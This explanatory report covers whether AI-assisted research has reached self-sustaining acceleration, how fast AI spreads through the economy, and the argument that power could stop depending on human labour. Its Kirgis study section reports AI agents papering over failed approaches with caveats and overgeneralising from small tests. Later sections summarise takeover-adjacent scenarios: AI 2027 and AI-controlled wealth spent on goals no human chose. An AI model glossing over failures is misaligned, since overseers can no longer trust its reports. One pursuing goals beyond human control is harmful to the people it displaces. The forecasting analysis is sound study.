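AI can speed up its own development without taking over all AI research, because better models make human researchers more productive, which helps them build better models. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of this loop to find out whether it had reached self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed.

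They chose that term because "recursive self-improvement" has no agreed meaning. Two of the paper's nine authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, point out in a note for METR that some people use it for any feedback from AI models to AI development, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without people. AI research in 2026 clearly meets the first definition but clearly not the second, so neither helps measure how strong the feedback is.

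### Three links in the loop

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links and express the strength of each as an elasticity:

1. The return to research is how much extra research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, the quantity *r* from the argument for a software explosion. Effort here includes the work of people and AI agents, and the computing power they use for experiments.
2. The effect of capability on research effort is how much more research gets done when models become more capable.
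3. The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability is how much more capable models become when the same computing power goes further.

The links form a chain, so their strengths multiply. If the product is above 1, the growth rate of efficiency keeps rising as efficiency improves. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls unless developers add people or chips.

### A threshold of 15%

Algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers at leading AI companies and the stock of chips have each roughly tripled every year. Because efficiency has grown at about the same rate as staff and chips, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at 1.

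For the third link they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Across past models, scores have risen by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, which makes the elasticity 6.5 in the units of their formula.

They have almost no direct evidence on the second link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be for the product to reach 1. The answer is 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would need a gain of about that size from that upgrade alone.

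The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, and each point raises research effort by 9%, so effort grows by a little under half. Hiring and new chips have to provide the rest of the doubling. In a fully automated laboratory, extra AI researchers could provide all of it.

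The result depends heavily on the first link. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would put the return at about 2.1. In the table, only the 15% threshold is Cunningham and colleagues' own result, and the others are new calculations using their formula.

| Return to research | Origin of the value | Gain needed per point |
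|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Ho and Whitfill's lowest estimate, halved in case half of past software progress needed growing training compute | 26% |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.2 | Ho and Whitfill's lowest estimate | 13% |
| 1.9 | Ho and Whitfill's highest estimate | 8% |
| 2.1 | Efficiency growing tenfold a year | 7% |

In the last two rows the threshold is below the estimated gain of 9%, which would mean self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. But Ho and Whitfill counted only researchers as effort, so the true return is lower if the computing power for experiments grew faster than the number of researchers. Effort may also now be growing faster than the threefold a year that Cunningham and colleagues assume. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

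The 9% is also uncertain, and probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only human work, which is one input to research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If human work counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% a point (also this report's own calculation). That would fit Anthropic's September 2026 system card, which found no sustained twofold acceleration.

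People outside Anthropic report smaller gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from early 2026 in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is a gain of 2 to 4% per point, even before allowing for the other inputs to research.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain rose from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, the recent effect would be about 19% a point, above the threshold, even though the average over all 16 points would still be 9%.

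Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation leaves out a slower feedback loop, in which better models earn revenue that pays for more chips and data. Including it would make acceleration easier to reach. But better algorithms may help mainly in larger training runs, in which case the value of 6.5 would be too high for a developer whose supply of chips had stopped growing.

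The faster growth of METR's time horizons since 2024 doesn't settle the matter either, because companies were also hiring and buying chips throughout.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop requires AI to get better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that improve algorithms "narrow" and those that raise output in the wider economy "broad". An AI system might become extremely good at making training code run faster, which a computer can time, while barely improving at managing a hospital, where good data is scarce and a decision's results may take months to appear.

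Narrow capabilities could therefore accelerate without broad ones, because this only requires the three links to be strong enough. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if each gain in algorithmic efficiency kept producing a large enough gain in them. Otherwise, AI companies could make very rapid progress on their own research while the economy changed at an ordinary pace.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They expect it to reach beyond AI research to other work that can be checked quickly and reliably, such as software and mathematics. It could become broad later if it led to the kind of algorithm Davidson describes, which learns new jobs from few examples.

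AI may also speed up some parts of AI research more than others. If two processes each use half of the computing power for training and AI can improve only one, efficiency can at most double before progress depends on the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve holds it back.

### Figures from inside the companies

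The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. People also have to review the code, and their reviews have become a bottleneck.

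The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they could have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

METR had already criticised an earlier staff survey in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued in the report that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the survey of little use as evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

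Tests with a fixed goal don't rely on self-reported gains. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the result depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

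In another study, Claude agents had more freedom and designed every experiment themselves. They worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, and were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

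Anthropic also tried to measure Claude's judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. This second copy rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview better in 64%.

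Cunningham and colleagues list the 64% figure among the best evidence for acceleration. The figure suggests that newer models choose better than older ones, but it doesn't show that they choose better than researchers do, because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher went wrong. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. As Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic's own models rated the work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building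 AI surging?*, the company based the index on Slack messages and other internal records.

A share of tasks isn't a measure of speed. If the 26% took no human time and the rest took as long as before, staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. Supervising Claude takes time, which lowers that figure, and Claude's help with the other tasks raises it. The index may also include work that nobody would have done without AI. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

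OpenAI made a similar claim in September, in *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's claim is therefore about the second link, and it doesn't establish that the whole loop can sustain itself.

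### An outside test of open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differs from its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented chips to produce its own paper.

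The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. Their early ideas resembled the ones the researchers had started with.

The agents failed when those ideas ran into trouble. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, based on small tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. An AI reviewer built into the system turned down every draft, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

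Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw many of the same failures. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team, which included Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits what it can do in advanced AI research. But the team released the reviews and many of the logs, and the graders' main complaints, such as that the AI drew a general conclusion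 from a few failed tests, don't depend on a preference for one method.

The agents that closed 97% of the gap in Anthropic's experiment had a score that showed whether each change had helped, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. This difference supports Cunningham and colleagues' expectation that AI will improve first at work that is easy to check.

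### Improvements within reach

Anthropic argues that AI research may not need much of the judgement that AI still lacks. Major new ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If AI does that work, each researcher can direct far more of it. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended.

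However, easy improvements to any algorithm can run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. Suppose 100 improvements to an algorithm remain and agents can find 60 of them. Once they have found those, running more agents achieves nothing, and progress returns to the human pace until a better model can find more of what remains.

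Several results up to early 2026 fit this picture. Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, and together these made training about 11% faster. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 successive records. AI systems helped with four recent records. Two contributions from AI cut training time by about 1% each, whereas Muon, a training method that people invented during the contest, cut it by 21%.

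Agents have improved since then. Kirgis and colleagues cite a later search by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat a human baseline on the same kind of task. This is consistent with the apple-picking model, in which each new generation of agents can reach improvements that the last one could not.

These jumps could together produce a self-sustaining acceleration if each were large enough. According to Cunningham and Shetty, each doubling of the length of task that agents can handle would have to produce improvements that more than double it again in the next generation. Whether that happens depends on how many improvements are slightly too hard for current agents to find, which nobody can count in advance.

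## "AI as Normal Technology" and the objection from slow adoption

However fast AI companies improve their models, AI changes the wider economy only when other people put it to use. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this will take decades. They call AI "normal" because they expect its effects to arrive gradually and people to stay in control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. They offer this view as both a median forecast and a recommendation, so some of the slowness they predict would come from people choosing to be careful.

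In a talk based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan predicted that most human work will eventually consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. He compared this to how the industrial revolution redefined work. The objection is therefore mainly about speed. A change of that size could meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI even if it took fifty years, because the industrial revolution was slow too. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power brought its gains only after 1830, six decades after James Watt patented his engine.

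### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to a changed economy into four stages, which call for different kinds of evidence.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) |
| Products | A code editor with AI | AI that can do a task may not do it reliably | Studies of how much a product helps people |
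| Early adoption | People building simple apps | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be dangerous | Surveys of use |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and habits have to change | Economic statistics |

The limit on methods matters least to the argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor think would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that benchmark scores are a good measure of how useful a product is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests the ability to remember and apply legal rules, which language models do well. A practising lawyer also has to find out what a client needs and notice which facts are missing. Benchmarks tend to leave out such work because it is hard to score automatically. They conclude that the easier a task is to measure, the less it usually resembles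 professional work, so rising scores lead people to overestimate AI's effect on the economy.

A product also has to work nearly every time. If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake in 82% of attempts. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. METR's time horizons describe tasks that a model completes in half its attempts, and few employers would accept that success rate from unsupervised software. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

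Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. *Lab vs. Life* (Newman, 2025) quotes the essay's example of a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. AlphaZero could learn chess in simulation, but self-driving cars had to be tested in the real world. They took more than two decades to develop because companies could move to harder driving conditions only after the cars had handled easier ones safely.

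Even when people have access to AI, they may not use it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for these figures estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time people spent using it. At that rate, using AI for every working hour would raise productivity by about 25%, or 1.1% a year over twenty years. Spreading the AI of 2024 to everyone would therefore not have transformed the economy, because a transformation would need AI that does much more.

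### Why factories took decades to use electricity well

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its power to each machine. Owners who switched to electricity kept the shafts and belts at first. *AI's three stage revolution* describes how they later gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines to suit the flow of materials.

That reorganisation took a long time. In an interview with Paul Krugman, *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson cites research by the economic historian Paul David and says that companies began installing electric motors in the 1880s but saw no large productivity gains for 30 to 40 years. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, adds that factories also needed new skills and business models. Computers followed a similar pattern. The economist Robert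 Solow joked in 1987 that they were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains arrived only in the late 1990s.

Only part of this delay applies to AI. Factory owners had to replace buildings and machinery that still worked, which AI for desk work doesn't require. But they also had to discover a better way of organising production, and companies that use AI have to do the same.

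Some organisations barely change even when failing to change is obviously harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. They also find that AI often speeds up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or other outside constraints slow the remaining steps. In law, competition may cancel the gains, since both sides can use AI to produce more arguments without improving the outcome.

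A job can also survive after AI becomes good at its main tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, who later co-wrote the 2026 paper on automated AI research, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, since the profession's survival doesn't seem to depend on any identified ability that radiologists have and AI lacks.

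### Whether AI would spread more easily

The best-known opposing view is in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, also wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's detailed reply to the essay.

Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that bought a prediction tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT only has to type a question. Because language models work with ordinary language, people can fit them into their existing work as they would an assistant, often without asking their employer.

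The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of AI. Alexander mentions a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. "Clinical decisions" covers more than diagnosis, so the figures may not contradict each other, but neither measures how often AI changed a patient's treatment.

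The comparison with electricity is weaker for AI that could do a whole job. Factories had to reorganise around electric motors because motors couldn't adapt to them, whereas a new employee can learn how an office already works. Newman suggests that people who expect fast adoption could argue that sufficiently flexible AI would do the same. They could add that start-ups and lightly regulated countries might use it first and outcompete everyone else. AI could even help plan the reorganisation. But someone would still have to accept liability for its mistakes, and new drugs would still need clinical trials.

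Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to learn many jobs only by doing them, so slow adoption would also slow AI progress. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He thinks self-driving cars took decades because current AI needs far more examples than people do, and that better algorithms could fix this. He is right that AI need not learn this slowly. But teenagers start with years of experience of the physical world, and safety would still limit how quickly a company could put a new system on the road.

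AI could also have large effects before most firms adopt it. The most important users in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models. Alexander expects superintelligence to help these companies overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own technical design. That is a good answer for hospitals and factories, but a weaker one for cyberattacks or weapons, where a few determined users can have large effects without wider adoption.

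### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that it will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything those humans do, faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect firms to hand tasks over to AI gradually, as the firms become convinced that it is reliable enough.

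Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. This concession matters because the AI-safety community's expectation is about what happens if such AI arrives. But the concession covers only AI that has been deployed, and they doubt that anyone could build strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, although they accept that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run.

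The central disagreement is therefore whether AI can become that capable before it spreads through the economy. *AI 2027* argues that it probably can, because AI companies could automate AI research first.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. In their guide, they add that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, but that a single breakthrough or disappointing model should not change people's confidence in their view. The Asterisk statement gives no equally explicit test for the *AI 2027* side. But *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, so full automation without an acceleration would be strong evidence against it.

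High benchmark scores can't settle the dispute, because both sides expected them. They thought AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra scored highly in September 2026. Both sides also expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October 2026 could already contradict this, if the results hold up and the model worked largely without human help.

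### How many firms use AI

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from less than a fifth to almost nine tenths, partly because surveys define use differently. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, reports results from a US Census Bureau survey that for several years asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the newer results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, uses the new question and weights firms by number of employees.

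*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey that asks individuals about their own work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

| Who the survey covers | What counts as using AI | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | Using it to produce goods or services | Start of 2024 | 4.6% |
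| US firms | Using it to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| US firms | Using it in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by employment | Using it in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US individuals | Using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms in four countries | Executives report that the firm uses it | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
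| Organisations in McKinsey's survey | Using it in at least one business function | 2025 | 88% |

The Census Bureau changed its survey question between September and December, which makes adoption appear to have almost doubled in three months. Growth looks much slower under the new question alone. The share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Data up to August on Poleg's dashboard show about a fifth of the smallest firms using AI and more than a third of the largest.

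None of these figures measures how much a firm uses AI. The executives in the four-country survey, for example, used it themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

### Users and revenue

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which many people cite as proof of unusually fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these were curious early users, and that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million. They also report that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. But use rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching to such a model automatically, so some barriers to adoption can evidently disappear as soon as a company improves its product.

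The revenue of AI companies is better evidence of fast adoption, because customers have to keep paying. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). In September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that it had more than tripled again to nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

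If both reports are right, the two companies take in about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach about 1% after two years and 9% after four. Today's small share is therefore weak evidence that AI will stay economically minor, though few large companies keep growing that fast. Revenue also doesn't show whether AI has made customers more productive.

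### Profits, productivity and jobs

So far, most firms report little benefit from AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax was flat at 37%. That measure can miss growing benefits, because it counts a firm the same whether AI adds 1% or 20% to its earnings.

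Yotzov and colleagues found even smaller effects. 89% of executives said AI had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. Employees in the United States instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

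A gain of 1.4% over three years is far from explosive growth, though it is about twice what Acemoglu expected over ten years, on a slightly different measure of productivity. Executives know their own firms well but may not know how quickly AI will improve. The survey also can't include firms that don't exist yet, and these could matter a great deal if AI works best in organisations designed around it.

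Research on software shows how gains at one stage can disappear by the next. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find users for it. Downloads may understate the benefit, though, because download counts exclude software that firms write for themselves.

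The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young workers. A 2025 Stanford study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, used American payroll data to estimate that generative AI had reduced the relative employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations by 16%. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment in this group was 19% below that of its peers.

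It is hard to tell how much of this AI caused. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The 2025 estimate allowed for changes that affected a whole firm, so a general hiring freeze can't easily explain it, but firms that cut mainly junior technical posts for other reasons could still produce the same pattern. Yotzov and colleagues also cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment up to 2024. But Denmark may be different, and the study ends before AI agents became common.

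### What today's adoption can show about stronger AI

The surveys are good evidence that better AI does not automatically bring large economic gains within a year or two. Benchmark scores rose sharply between 2024 and 2026, but most firms saw little change in productivity. Anyone who expects the next improvement to have a much larger effect has to explain why.

The best available explanation is that AI that does a whole job differs from AI that does most of one, because output depends on how much time people still spend on each task. If AI halves that time, one person can complete twice as many tasks as without AI. If more reliable AI cut it to 5% of the original, that person could complete twenty times as many. Output could therefore rise sharply after years of modest results, as long as there was enough demand and no other step held up the work.

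Slow adoption of today's AI doesn't rule this out, because *AI 2027* also predicted gradual adoption before strong AGI. It doesn't support the *AI 2027* forecast either, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted the same thing. It would be more useful to track how much human checking AI work still needs and how long firms take to benefit from each new model. For example, if firms designed around AI began replacing established competitors within a few years, the comparison with electricity would look much weaker, even if strong AGI did not yet exist.

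## The argument that power would no longer depend on human labour

Governments and companies depend on people to work, fight, pay taxes and follow orders. Because people can refuse, rulers and employers have had to take some account of what they want. If AI did the work, most people would lose that leverage, even in an economy that grew by 2% a year. The argument therefore does not depend on rapid economic growth, and slow adoption of AI would delay the loss of leverage but would not refute the argument.

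*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It calls an economy, culture or state "aligned" to the extent that it produces what people want. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without people. The paper suggests that the implicit influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces people. This requires only that each firm or government keep choosing the cheaper or more effective option, not a sudden leap in AI or a machine that plots against anyone.

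The premise that dependence protects people is only partly true. Slave owners depended on slaves' labour and gave them almost nothing in return. In several Gulf states, migrants do most of the private-sector work and have few political rights. Labour gives people power only if they can withhold it. The argument therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that people whose work has no value have one less way to resist bad treatment.

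### An economy with less need for people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. People mostly produce things for other people, who pay for them with wages. If AI replaced human labour, companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because a firm that required human approval for every decision would fall behind. Employers also have to follow minimum-wage and safety rules for human workers, while few such rules apply to AI. As workers come to expect automation, they have less reason to spend years on training, which makes them easier to replace.

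The loss could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer, but their share of spending and decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

Absolute disempowerment is much more speculative. It would harm everyone only if AI systems controlled wealth in practice and spent it on goals that no human owner chose. A milder version requires only a few human owners, whose data centres could drive up the price of electricity for everyone else.

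### Why wages can hold while labour's share disappears

The economist Pascual Restrepo, a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, gives reasons to expect relative disempowerment without falling wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any useful work, including physical work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He divides work into two kinds:

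- **Bottleneck work** has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science.
- **Supplementary work** can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics.

AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with growth. People may still do some of it alongside AI. Only people may do some supplementary work, where their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

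A worker then earns at most the value of the computing power that would replace them. Suppose that one unit of computing power produces $1 of output a year, and that replacing a worker takes 100,000 units. An economy with 100 such workers would develop like this:

| Units of computing power | Total output | Wage per worker | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $20 million | $100,000 | 50% |
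| 100 million | $110 million | $100,000 | 9% |
| 1 billion | $1.01 billion | $100,000 | 1% |

The owners of computing power receive the rest.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what people produced before and earn the old wages. In a competitive economy, their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much, because otherwise moving them into the zone would raise output. This holds for workers as a group, but individuals can still lose. Wages may drop suddenly for people with a certain skill when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

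Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less certain that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. That difference helps explain why Korinek and Suh found that wages collapse as automation becomes complete. In their model, scarce human labour earns a premium while some tasks still require it, and the premium vanishes once machines can do them all.

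The argument from the AI-free zone also assumes that nothing except computing power and human skill is scarce. If people in the zone had to compete with AI companies for land, they might earn less than before. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy and that wages and rents combined would still rise, but this rise would not help a worker who owns no land.

The prediction about labour's share is more robust than the one about wages. If replacement costs cap wages and output grows without limit, the share must approach zero, though not necessarily quickly. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers, equivalent to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI forecasts for AI chips, it would take 12 to 17 years to match eight billion brains. Labour could still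 earn about half of all income at that point. But comparisons of computers with brains are very rough, and Epoch AI's estimates based on the text that models process imply a faster change.

### If physical work stays expensive to automate

Moravec's paradox is the observation that some tasks people find easy, such as walking over rough ground, are hard for machines, while some that people find hard, such as arithmetic, are easy for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) uses this pattern to argue that workers could keep a large share of income.

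His example is an economy that depends equally on cognitive and physical work. Replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by 22% a year. AI takes over the cognitive work after about 11.5 years, and labour's share falls to half. It stays there until AI can do the physical work too, about 92 years from the start, and then falls to zero.

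The numbers are illustrative, and the delay depends heavily on them. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the 92 years would shrink to about 20. Restrepo's model already allows some tasks to require far more computing power to automate than others. Labour keeps a share permanently only if AI can never do some essential physical task or if computing power stops growing.

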